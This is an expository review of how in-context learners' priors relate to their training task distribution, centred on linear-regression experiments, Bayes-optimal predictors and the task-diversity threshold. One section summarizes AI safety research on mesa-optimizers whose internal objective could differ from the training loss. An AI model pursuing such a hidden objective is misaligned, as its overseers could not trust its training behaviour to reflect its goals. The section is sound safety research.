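# In-context learners and their training: how the inductive biases compare

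## The outer training, the learner it produces, and how their biases are compared

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a task based on examples in its input while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The term became common with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 worked examples of a task as plain text, typically 10 to 100 of them, and had it complete one more. They described two nested loops. In the outer loop, gradient descent changes the weights over a large body of text. The inner loop runs within a single forward pass, the network's computation from input to output, and changes only the activations, the intermediate values computed along the way. Their definition leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the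 examples or recognises one from its training.

Nobody can list the tasks in a web corpus or their frequencies, so researchers often use linear regression to study what kind of learner the outer loop produces. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), a task is a hidden vector $w$, and a prompt is a sequence of pairs $(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots$ in which each $y$ equals $w^\top x$ plus random noise. In the smallest case, with one dimension and one example, the prompt might contain the pair $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$, followed by a second input $x = 1$, and the network has to predict the missing $y$.

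The outer training draws a task, generates a sequence from it, measures the squared error of the network's prediction at every position, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for hundreds of thousands of batches, after which the weights are frozen. The network's predictions on a new sequence still improve as it sees more pairs, and the in-context learner produces this improvement. The outer training's data are whole sequences, and its hypotheses are settings of the weights. The in-context learner's data are the few pairs in one prompt, and its hypotheses are regression vectors. Because the two learners have different data and hypotheses, their inductive biases may differ.

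### Bias, prior and posterior

Any finite set of examples is compatible with many rules, so a learner that predicts anything new has to add assumptions. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on compositionality in language and neural networks, calls these assumptions "inductive bias". They can come from the architecture (a convolutional network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image), from a penalty on large weights, or from training on a chosen distribution of tasks. The last source makes in-context learners interesting, because it means that one learner's bias is produced by another learner.

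In Bayesian terms, an inductive bias is a prior, the weight a learner gives to each hypothesis before it sees any examples. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability of the observed examples under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Saying that a network has a prior describes its behaviour, and the network need not contain a table of prior weights. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) accordingly treats such networks as behaving "as if" they performed Bayesian inference. This description can fail outside the conditions of training. In the same paper, every network tested predicted worse once sequences grew longer than those it had trained on.

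### Why the training loss fixes a prior

The outer training minimizes an average error over tasks, and that alone determines which prior the best possible learner would have. Write $S$ for everything the network has seen so far, including the new input $x$, and $f(S)$ for its output. For any given $S$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(S)-y)^2 \mid S\big] = \big(f(S) - \mathbb{E}[y \mid S]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid S).$$

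The network has no influence over the variance term. It can bring the other term to zero by outputting $\mathbb{E}[y \mid S]$, the average of $y$ given everything in the prompt. Because the noise averages to zero, this equals

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid S] = \int w^\top x \; p(w \mid S)\, dw, \qquad p(w \mid S) \propto p(w) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

So the predictor with the lowest expected loss averages over tasks in proportion to their posterior probability, and the prior $p(w)$ in the formula is the frequency with which the outer training draws each task. Averaging the loss over tasks makes this Bayesian predictor optimal, so nobody has to build Bayes' rule into the network.

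The result also holds for log loss, as *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows. Here the network outputs probabilities for the next symbol, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came. If $\xi$ is the posterior-weighted mixture of all tasks and $\pi$ the network, the network's expected excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi)$, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. An earlier review by DeepMind researchers, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), described the same idea as amortization, meaning that computation done during training replaces an inference that would otherwise require a hard integral for every new sequence.

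The derivation describes an ideal case, and Genewein and colleagues list its assumptions: the network is expressive enough to represent the mixture, optimization converges fully, there is enough data, and the inputs are like those seen in training. If one of these fails, the trained network may have a different prior from the one implied by its loss, and only experiments can determine which prior it has.

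Another of their results shows how much of the prior is stored in the weights. They trained networks to predict coin flips, with every coin bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. They then searched for an input prefix that would make the networks predict ideally when each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. They found none, even among prefixes made of freely tuned vectors instead of symbols, though changing the weights could produce ideal predictions. In theory, this is because flips can only narrow a uniform prior to a single peak, while the target mixture has two. Examples in the context condition a prior but cannot in general replace it with another.

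### Two predictors for linear regression

In the regression experiments the question of the right prior has two candidate answers. Raventós and colleagues drew a finite set of $M$ vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$ from a standard Gaussian distribution and generated all training sequences from these. The loss then calls for a prior with equal weight on the $M$ vectors and none anywhere else. The corresponding Bayes-optimal predictor, which they call dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), is the memorizing predictor. It estimates

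$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(l)\top}x_j)^2\big)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Each stored vector counts more the better it fits the examples. The generalizing predictor puts its prior on the whole Gaussian population from which the $M$ vectors came. With the inputs as rows of a matrix $X$ and the targets in a vector $\mathbf{y}$, the posterior average is ridge regression:

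$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{y}.$$

Suppose the one-example prompt has $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the noise level of most of their experiments, and training contained only the tasks $w = -1$ and $w = +1$. The example $y = 0.5$ is 0.5 away from the prediction of $w = +1$ and 1.5 away from that of $w = -1$, so the likelihoods are proportional to $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$ and $e^{-4.5} \approx 0.011$. The posterior gives 98.2% to $w = +1$, and the memorizing predictor outputs $0.982 - 0.018 \approx 0.96$. Ridge regression outputs $0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40$. Least squares, which has no prior and takes the slope that best fits the example, outputs 0.50.

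The table also gives each predictor's average distance from the noise-free answer, both when the tasks come from the pair and when they come from the Gaussian. The prompt has one example and a query, both at $x = 1$.

| Predictor | Output after $(1, 0.5)$ | Mean squared error, tasks −1 and +1 | Mean squared error, Gaussian tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Generalizing (ridge) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
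| Least squares | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each Bayesian predictor has the lower error on its own task distribution, but the memorizing one has a large error on tasks outside its list. More examples do not fix this. If the true slope is 0.5 and the prompt holds four copies of the pair $(1, 0.5)$, ridge regression's estimate of the slope rises to 0.47, while the memorizing predictor's moves to within a millionth of 1. The two predictors give an exact form to the question Brown and colleagues left open, since the memorizing one can only identify old tasks and the generalizing one can learn new ones.

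### Three comparisons

Claims about the inductive bias of in-context learning often confuse three comparisons. The learner's prior can be compared with the task distribution, with the biases of gradient descent and the network architecture, or with some measure of simplicity. These are easy to confuse, as the ridge answer of 0.40 shows. The Gaussian task distribution implies this answer. Plain gradient descent on the single example also comes close to it, reaching 0.395 after seven steps on half the squared error, starting from $w = 0$ with step size 0.2. The slope is also smaller than the least-squares fit, so one could attribute it to a preference for simple, small-coefficient answers.

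Changing the task distribution makes the explanations predict different outputs. Suppose the training slopes clustered around 3 with variance 1. The Bayes-optimal answer to the same prompt would then be 1.00, twice the least-squares slope, whereas gradient descent from zero and a preference for small coefficients would both still give at most 0.50. A network that outputs 1.00 therefore has a prior that reflects its training tasks.

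The comparison with the task distribution is the most exact, because in regression both candidate predictors have formulas. Raventós and colleagues gave the same prompts to the network and to each predictor and averaged the squared difference between the outputs. Short prompts and unseen tasks are the most informative, because all reasonable priors converge on the same answer when a prompt has many examples, and a network can score well on training tasks by matching either predictor. The comparison also has to specify which distribution is the standard. A network that matches ridge regression after training on a finite list of tasks is calibrated to the population the list was drawn from, rather than to the prior that is optimal for its training loss. Raventós and colleagues observed this above a certain number of training tasks, the task-diversity threshold.

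Explaining such a departure means looking at gradient descent and the architecture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, separates the question of which functions a network can represent from the question of which of those functions the training algorithm implicitly prefers. For in-context learning, this preference influences which learner the outer training arrives at among the reachable weight settings. Studying that preference is a different experiment from training a second network by gradient descent directly on the examples of one task and testing whether it generalizes as the in-context learner does. The two experiments can give different results, because gradient descent could favour in-context learners that behave nothing like gradient descent.

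The mechanism inside the network doesn't settle the matter either. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the rival accounts, including implicit Bayesian inference and an approximation of gradient descent within the forward pass. These two can both be true, because gradient descent describes how the network computes and Bayesian inference describes what it outputs. The seven steps to 0.395 show that a descent procedure, stopped at the right time, can land almost exactly on a Bayesian answer.

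### Simple hypotheses and simple learners

What counts as a simplicity bias depends on how simplicity is measured, and several measures are in use. Description length is the number of symbols in the shortest program or formula that specifies a hypothesis. Other measures count adjustable parameters or add up the size of the coefficients, as ridge regression in effect does. Fourier frequency measures how quickly the sine waves that make up a function oscillate. These measures can rank hypotheses differently even in easy cases. By description length, $\sin(1000x)$ is simpler than a gentle curve through twenty arbitrary points, because its formula is very short and the curve takes about twenty numbers to specify. By Fourier frequency, the curve is simpler because it oscillates much more slowly. A speed prior, which gives less weight to hypotheses that take more computation, produces yet another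 ordering.

It also matters whether a bias is measured in a model's internal states or in its answers. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) analyse how a model's internal representations settle as the context grows and as the signal passes through the layers. They prove that this process favours smooth, low-frequency representations, and they confirm experimentally the robustness to high-frequency noise that their theory predicts. This is a simplicity bias in the model's internal states by one clear measure, but the proof does not show whether the same model gives more weight to smooth answers when the examples permit several.

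A learner can also be simple without preferring simple hypotheses. For 16,384 training tasks in eight dimensions, the memorizing predictor has to store 131,072 numbers. Ridge regression is much simpler, since it needs only a short formula and the noise variance. Yet it prefers only small regression vectors, not those with mostly zero entries, which take fewer symbols to write down. In an extreme case, a one-line program could treat every possible labelling of unseen points as equally likely, and it would never generalize. Conversely, a learner might strongly favour short formulas but need an enormous table of prior weights to do so. So even if the outer training is biased toward compact networks, the in-context learners it produces may not favour compact explanations.

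### Learned optimization

AI safety researchers also ask what a learner inherits from the process that made it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the training algorithm the base optimizer. They call the network it produces a mesa-optimizer if the network itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective. They warn that the base optimizer's safety properties may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer. Their main concern is that the internal objective could differ from the training loss and still lead to good performance on the training data. Many in-context learners fall outside their definition, since a network can compute a ridge estimate without searching, but they share the structure of one learner inside another.

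They expected almost every base optimizer to have some simplicity bias, and argued that this bias favours general procedures over stored answers. A program that solves any maze can be shorter than a list of the turns through one long maze, so a search for short programs might find the general solver even with a single maze to train on. This argument is about how simple the learner is, and it leaves open which hypotheses the learner would itself favour.

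A toy model in the same paper connects learned optimization with the diversity of tasks. The base optimizer has a total effort $P$ to spend and faces $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Producing a network that does an amount $x$ of its own optimization costs $f(x)$. The remainder gets spread over all $N$ situations, so each one receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If the training effort required is proportional to the amount of learned optimization, $f(x) = cx$, more learned optimization helps exactly when $N$ exceeds $c$. As the number of situations grows, it becomes better to build something that works out each answer on the spot than to prepare an answer for each situation. Hubinger and colleagues said the model rests on many questionable simplifications and offered it as a theoretical consideration, without an experiment.

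## Regression with an unlimited supply of tasks

When outer training draws a fresh task for every sequence, the network has no fixed list of tasks to memorize. Minimizing the loss then requires a prior over the whole population of tasks, and there is only one Bayes-optimal predictor to compare the network with.

### Linear functions, trees and small networks

Most later experiments copy the design that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues used in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). They trained a transformer from scratch on prompts made of input–output pairs. For each prompt they drew a new function from a fixed class and new inputs from a 20-dimensional standard Gaussian. The basic class was noiseless linear functions, with weight vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian. Training took 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, so the network was trained on about 32 million weight vectors.

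With fewer than 20 examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit such a prompt exactly. The Bayes-optimal predictor averages over them, and the average is the shortest vector that fits. This is because positive and negative values are equally likely in every direction the examples have not constrained, so they cancel. After $k$ examples, the predictor's expected squared error is $1 - k/20$ times that of always answering zero, so half the error remains at 10 examples and none at 20. The network of Garg and colleagues came close to this least-squares solution, with an error of 0.02 on the same scale at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. It could not have reached this accuracy by looking up a stored task, because even the nearest of the 32 million training vectors would leave an error of about 0.2 on a typical new task.

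The linear result gives only limited evidence about the prior. Without noise, any prior that treats all directions alike leads to the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, even if the prior has much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

The sparse case, where only a few of the 20 weights were nonzero, is more informative. The network beat least squares and matched the Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero by penalizing the sum of their absolute values. The architecture and training algorithm were the same as before, so the preference for sparse answers must have come from the tasks. For decision trees, the network did better than standard tree-learning algorithms. For small neural networks, it did about as well as training a network of the same shape on the prompt by gradient descent. The Bayes-optimal predictor is hard to compute for these last two classes, so it's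 unclear how much better the network could have done.

### Networks trained to imitate a chosen prior

If the task distribution fixes the prior, one can also choose a prior and generate tasks to match. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) did this in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* and called the resulting models prior-data fitted networks. They drew artificial datasets from a prior, hid some of the outputs, and trained a transformer to predict them. The method requires only sampling from the prior, whereas the usual approximations to Bayesian inference require evaluating probability densities.

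Their network outputs a distribution for $y$ as a histogram. They trained it with log loss, so its target is the posterior predictive distribution, meaning the probability of each possible $y$ given the examples. They also gave the network no information about the order of the examples, which is irrelevant to a Bayesian who treats them as independent draws.

Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves, allow an exact test of the network's predictions because their posteriors have a formula. Given two data points, the network's means and confidence intervals were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones. The approximation stayed close for datasets of up to 2,000 examples, and it improved as Müller and colleagues trained the network on more datasets.

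In the next experiment, properties such as the smoothness and scale of the curves were unknown, so the posterior predictive distribution had no exact formula. Log loss can still rank the methods by their distance from the true distribution, and the network came closer than either of the two standard approximations. It was over 200 times faster than the first, which fits a single best value for each unknown property, and at least 1,000 times faster than the second, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from the posterior.

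A network can predict $y$ well without outputting what it has inferred about the hidden parameters. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to produce samples of the parameters. On real datasets, the samples were similar in quality to those from MCMC or variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Both methods are usually approximate, so this comparison is less precise than the one with exact Gaussian processes.

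### Measuring the distance to the Bayes-optimal predictor

Researchers most often compare loss curves, plotting the error of the network and of the Bayes-optimal predictor against the number of examples. In general two predictors can have the same average error and still disagree on individual prompts. The Bayes-optimal predictor is an exception, because no other predictor can reach its loss. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, build on this identity, which averages the split of the squared error over prompts with $k = 1, \dots, p$ examples:

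$$R(f) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\mathbb{E}\big[(f(S_k) - f_{\text{Bayes}}(S_k))^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(g(x_{k+1}) \mid S_k)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

Here $g$ is the true function, $S_k$ is a prompt with $k$ examples and a query, and $R$ measures error against the noise-free answer. If a network's loss exceeds the optimum by 0.01, its outputs differ from the Bayes-optimal ones by 0.1 in root mean square. So a network with near-optimal loss also has near-optimal outputs, but only on average over prompts drawn from the training distribution.

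Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, also recovered the weights implied by a network's predictions. They kept the examples in the prompt fixed, asked for predictions at $2d$ new inputs in $d$ dimensions, and solved the resulting equations for the weight vector. This vector defines the linear function the network is in effect using, so one can compare it with the Bayes-optimal estimate even where the losses are similar.

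### Many function families, and mixtures of them

The most exact test by Panwar and colleagues used a mixture of two kinds of linear task in ten dimensions. The first weight was always $3$ in one kind and always $-3$ in the other, each kind made up half of the training prompts, and the other nine weights were standard Gaussian. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the mixture is

$$f_{\text{mix}}(S) = \beta_1(S)\, f_1(S) + \beta_2(S)\, f_2(S),$$

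where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the optimal predictors for each kind alone and $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ are the posterior probabilities of the two kinds.

Suppose the only example has a first input of 1, the squares of the other nine inputs sum to 9, and $y = 3$. Then $y$ is Gaussian with variance 9, and its mean is $3$ under the first kind of task and $-3$ under the second, so the example is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely under the first kind. The posterior probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the Bayes-optimal estimate of the first weight is $3 \times (0.88 - 0.12) \approx 2.28$. A learner that first decided which kind of task it faced and then solved it would use 3.

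The transformer's implied weights were almost identical to those of the mixture predictor at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that the network first recognizes the task and then solves it. The result rules out a hard choice between the two kinds of task, but a network that ran two separate solvers and blended their answers by posterior probability would also match the mixture predictor.

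They repeated the comparison for linear tasks with dense, sparse, sign-valued and low-rank weights, and for nonlinear families including Fourier series, products of pairs of inputs, and wavelets. Where they could compute the Bayes-optimal predictor, the networks agreed with it. For the harder families, they compared the networks with MCMC or, where MCMC did not converge, with methods that earlier work had found near-optimal. The evidence is therefore weaker for more complex families.

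The claim is also hard to refute as they state it. They attribute Bayesian behaviour to "high-capacity" transformers, meaning that some sufficiently large model shows it for the task at hand. A failed match doesn't refute this, because a larger network might have succeeded. In Lin and Lee (2024), *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, a ten-layer transformer approximated the Bayes-optimal predictor in varied settings, but less easily as the number of dimensions and mixture components grew. *Universal priors* (2026) adds a control for easy problems. Each task is itself a prior distribution over hidden parameters, and the researchers deliberately chose sets of 2, 5 or 10 such priors on which even the optimal estimator makes sizeable errors. The transformer's distance from the optimal estimator was small relative to those errors, so the agreement did not come from the problem being easy.

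### How the gap shrinks with training

More outer training can reduce the Bayes gap but not the posterior variance, which falls only when the prompt contains more examples. Wakayama and Suzuki bound the expected Bayes gap after training on $N$ prompts of length $p$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$m^{-2\alpha/D} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where $m$ is the number of features the network computes from each example, $D$ is the number of input dimensions plus one, and $\alpha \le 1$ measures how smoothly the Bayes-optimal answer changes with the examples. More features allow a finer approximation but take more data to fit. The $1/N$ term limits what longer prompts can achieve, since each prompt comes from a single task however long it is.

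With the best choice of $m$, the first two terms together shrink as $(pN)^{-2\alpha/(D+2\alpha)}$. For five input dimensions and $\alpha = 1$, the exponent is $-1/4$, so halving this part of the bound takes 16 times as much data. The proof covers only a simplified transformer that averages the features of all examples with equal weight. It does not extend to a standard transformer, because the weight given to each example there depends on the prompt.

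Their experiments used a standard transformer, trained on a mixture of linear functions and functions linear in $\tanh(x)$. They varied $N$ from 128 to 8,192 and $p$ from 1 to 14, and the gap generally fell as either increased. A formula of the same form as the bound explained 91% of the variance in the measured gaps, compared with 3% for a formula using only $N$ and 2% for one using only $p$. The single-variable formulas were easy to beat, because the pooled data varied in both quantities. Wakayama and Suzuki claim support only for the general trend, not for the exact exponents.

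After training on 12.8 million prompts, the gap was below 0.01. Within three or four examples, the network's error also approached that of a Bayesian predictor given the task's family in advance. A second theorem explains this speed. If each example favours the true family on average, the posterior probability of the wrong families falls exponentially with the number of examples.

The match is less close in a harder version with three families and more noise. The table shows mean squared errors, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

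| Noise $\sigma$ | Examples | Transformer | Bayes-optimal | Bayes-optimal, told the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 23.94 | 22.43 | 6.12 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

At the lowest noise level, the transformer's error is 6% above the optimum after one example and 43% above it after five, although the absolute excess shrinks from 1.1 to 0.05. The relative error gap probably grows because outer training adds up squared errors over all positions, so a small excess late in the prompt hardly affects the total. A network can therefore have a tiny Bayes gap overall and still be noticeably worse than Bayes-optimal at the positions where precise answers are possible.

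### Where the match fails

The training loss constrains the network only on prompts that outer training could have produced. Changing the inputs is the cleanest way to test the network on other prompts, because the posterior over weight vectors depends on how probable the outputs are given the inputs, not on how common the inputs are. An exact Bayesian learner would therefore apply the same rule to unusual inputs. If a network predicts less accurately than ridge regression on those inputs, it has learned an approximation to Bayes' rule that is accurate only for familiar inputs.

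Garg and colleagues found that in-context learning of linear functions still worked under some shifts of this kind, including when examples and queries came from different distributions, though other work has found it vulnerable. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the change in the Bayes gap is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new prompt distributions. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant depends on how sharply the network's output can change with its input, so the bound can be too loose to be useful.

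Longer prompts are also a distribution shift. For these, the theorems in *Universal priors* assume an $\alpha$-posterior rather than assuming that ordinary Bayesian inference continues. An $\alpha$-posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$, which changes how much the examples count relative to the prior.

Unusual tasks cause a different kind of failure, because even the Bayes-optimal predictor does badly on them. For example, consider ridge regression with noise variance 0.25 and a prior of variance 1 on the slope. If the true slope is 10 and the prompt holds only the pair $(1, 10)$, which lies exactly on the true line, the estimated slope is $10/1.25 = 8$. A network that also estimates 8 has matched its training prior perfectly, but its estimate is off by 2.

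Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, analyse how the shape of the prior affects such errors. For a true task $\theta^*$ and $T$ examples, they bound the average divergence between the tasks the posterior favours and the true one. The part of the bound that depends on the prior is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)},$$

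where $\pi$ is the density of the training tasks. Heavy-tailed priors, which give extreme tasks more weight, make this term smaller for tasks far from the centre. At ten standard deviations the logarithm is about 51 for a Gaussian but only 9.7 for a Student-$t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. At one standard deviation the Gaussian has the advantage, with 1.4 against 1.8.

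Their regression experiments show the same crossover. They trained transformers on tasks drawn from Student-$t$ distributions of equal variance and tested them on tasks whose mean they had shifted from zero. With unlimited training tasks, lighter tails gave lower error for small shifts and heavier tails gave lower error for large ones. When they trained on few tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage. Their theory predicts this, since a small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution represents it poorly. These tests measure total prediction error, so they do not separate error caused by an unsuitable prior from error caused by approximating that prior badly.

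Training on fewer tasks also increases error more when earlier values in a sequence influence later ones. Azizian and Hasan found that cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for a random process with long memory but barely changed it for a similar process with weaker memory.

### What matching outputs reveal about the learner

The agreement in these experiments is good evidence that the in-context learner's prior follows the task distribution, at least for prompts like those in training, but weak evidence about the biases of the outer training. With unlimited tasks, any extra preference that moves predictions away from the Bayes-optimal ones raises the loss, so successful training should remove it. Gradient descent could still favour some in-context learners over others without any visible effect on these outputs.

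The outputs also do not show which procedure the network uses, since it could reach the ridge answer by gradient steps or by the matrix formula. Recovering the implied weights does not settle this, because they are inferred from the network's answers and need not exist inside it. The same problem limited what Panwar and colleagues could learn about the procedure, and they offer only preliminary evidence that gradient descent inside the network approximates Bayesian inference.

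Wakayama and Suzuki's proof constructs a network that works very differently from any textbook algorithm. The network sorts the examples into a soft histogram, then maps the histogram to an answer by extending known values of the Bayes-optimal predictor to nearby cases. It never computes a posterior over tasks, but with enough features its answers come arbitrarily close to the Bayesian ones. The construction does not guarantee this outside the region the histogram covers.

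## Regression with a fixed set of training tasks

With a fixed list of training tasks, the memorizing predictor achieves the lowest training loss, while ridge regression is best for new tasks. If a network trained on such a list ends up close to ridge regression, something other than the training loss must explain it. Raventós and colleagues varied the length of the list to find out when this happens.

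### The experiment

In their standard setting, regression vectors had 8 components, prompts held up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. The network was a scaled-down version of GPT-2 with 8 layers, 2 attention heads and activation vectors of width 128. The number of listed tasks, $M$, was a power of two and at most $2^{20}$, about a million. Training took 500,000 steps of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in total, regardless of the number of tasks. Each sequence combined a random vector from the list with new inputs and new noise, so only the tasks repeated. Each task came up about 4 million times when the list had 32 tasks, and about 120 times when it had $2^{20}$.

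For each trained network, they computed the squared error on the training tasks and on new tasks drawn from the Gaussian distribution, and the network's distance from each of the two predictors.

The memorizing predictor has an advantage on the tasks in its list, even when the list is long. At the last position in the prompt, a predictor has 15 examples. Least squares then has an expected squared error of $0.25 \times 8/(15-8-1) \approx 0.33$ beyond the noise, and ridge regression has slightly less. The memorizing predictor's error is far smaller even with 32,768 tasks on the list, because 15 examples are usually enough to identify the right one. A network that behaves like ridge regression lacks this advantage.

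### Where more training changes direction

With up to about $2^6 = 64$ training tasks, the network of Raventós and colleagues had almost the same error as the memorizing predictor. Its error was near the optimum on the training tasks and high on new ones. With more training tasks, its error on those tasks rose above the optimum, but it did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks. At the largest values of $M$, its error was close to that of ridge regression on both training and new tasks.

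For a fixed amount of training, this change is gradual. It may happen because each task comes up less often when the list is longer, so the networks don't have time to learn it. If so, more data per task should bring them closer to the memorizing predictor at every value of $M$.

To check, they doubled and then quadrupled the batch size at the same number of steps. Below $2^{14}$ tasks, the networks did move toward the memorizing predictor. From $2^{15}$ tasks upward, the networks moved toward ridge regression, even on the listed tasks, where predictors with a lower training loss exist. The task-diversity threshold, the number of tasks at which the direction reverses, is therefore between $2^{14}$ (16,384) and $2^{15}$ (32,768).

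Defined this way, the threshold concerns the effect of additional training, so a network just above it may not yet match ridge regression, and one just below it may already do well on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues argue that the gradual change must become steeper as data increase, since networks on the two sides move apart. They also argue that it would become a sudden jump with infinitely many sequences per task, though that jump is an extrapolation from three batch sizes.

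### Simpler explanations

Longer training did not remove the threshold. Doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold as doubling the batch size, and networks trained on the same number of sequences behaved similarly with batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512. For a smaller network with 4 layers and width 64, the threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and it stayed in that range with eight times the data.

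With few training tasks, these smaller networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The step at which they came closest grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled it. Above $2^{10}$ tasks this relationship no longer held. The networks' learning curves resembled those of networks trained on unlimited tasks, and they were still approaching ridge regression when training ended at 2 million steps. However, the learning rate fell to zero by the end of each run, which would also slow any late return to memorizing, so these runs do not settle the dispute over whether the departure from memorizing lasts.

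Even a long list of training tasks leaves sizable gaps between them, which makes it less plausible that a network does well on new tasks because each resembles one on the list. In eight dimensions, a typical regression vector has length 2.8, and the nearest of $2^{15}$ listed vectors is still about 0.9 away. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by moving gradually from one listed vector to another, keeping the length at the average of the two, so that the midpoints were far from both. With $2^5$ tasks, the network's error followed that of the memorizing predictor all along the path. With $2^{10}$, it did better than the memorizing predictor in the middle but worse than ridge regression, and with $2^{15}$ it did as well as ridge regression.

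*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) includes a similar comparison without noise. Transformers trained on few tasks again did about as well as the memorizing predictor on tasks between the listed ones, and those trained on more tasks did better. Departing from the memorizing predictor adds especially large error on the listed tasks here, because a single example is in principle enough to identify the listed vector behind it. After that example, the memorizing predictor makes no further errors on those tasks, while a general method needs as many examples as there are dimensions.

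Perhaps the network memorizes the list but stores each vector imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues modelled this with a smoothed memorizing predictor, whose prior has a Gaussian bump around each listed vector instead of a point. They chose the bump width that gave the lowest error on new tasks, but the network still did better when trained on $2^{13}$ or more tasks. This tests only one kind of imprecision, though. The listed vectors already have the variance of the population, so adding bumps around them makes the overall prior too wide. A memory that also shrank each vector toward zero could come arbitrarily close to the Gaussian prior, and its predictions would then approach those of ridge regression.

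The last alternative is that transformers have a built-in bias toward ridge regression. To test this, they drew the components of each vector from a Laplace distribution, which produces more values near zero and more extreme values than a Gaussian. Ridge regression is not optimal for this population, so they approximated the optimal predictor with a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. The threshold again fell between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, and above it more data again lowered the error on new tasks. The networks therefore seem to move toward whatever predictor suits the population from which the training tasks were drawn.

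### How the threshold grows with dimension

Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment in 16 and 32 dimensions, keeping the signal-to-noise ratio constant. They used a larger network, with 12 layers and width 256, so that it could match ridge regression in the hardest case. The last column shows the approximate threshold divided by the number of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Examples per prompt | Noise variance | Threshold (tasks) | Tasks per dimension |
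|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0.25 | about $2^{14}$ | 2,048 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.5 | about $2^{15}$ | 2,048 |
| 32 | 64 | 1 | about $2^{16}$ | 2,048 |

The exact agreement in the last column is partly luck, since the experiment locates each threshold only to within about a factor of two. But growth of this order is much slower than the memorizing predictor would need. In $D$ dimensions, halving the typical distance from a new task to the nearest listed one requires a list $2^D$ times as long, which is 256 times as long in 8 dimensions and more than 4 billion times in 32. At $2^{20}$ tasks, the network stayed about equally close to ridge regression in every dimension tried, while the memorizing predictor fell further behind as the dimension grew.

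### Weight decay and network size

Memorizing gives a lower training loss at every list length, so the loss cannot explain why the direction changes at $2^{14}$ or $2^{15}$ tasks. The obvious candidate explanation is regularization, meaning anything in training that favours some weight settings over others regardless of how well they fit the data.

Weight decay is an explicit form of regularization that shrinks all weights a little at every step. When Raventós and colleagues increased it over three orders of magnitude, the threshold fell consistently. The networks above the threshold ended up further from ridge regression, so strong weight decay discouraged memorizing but also made the general solution less accurate.

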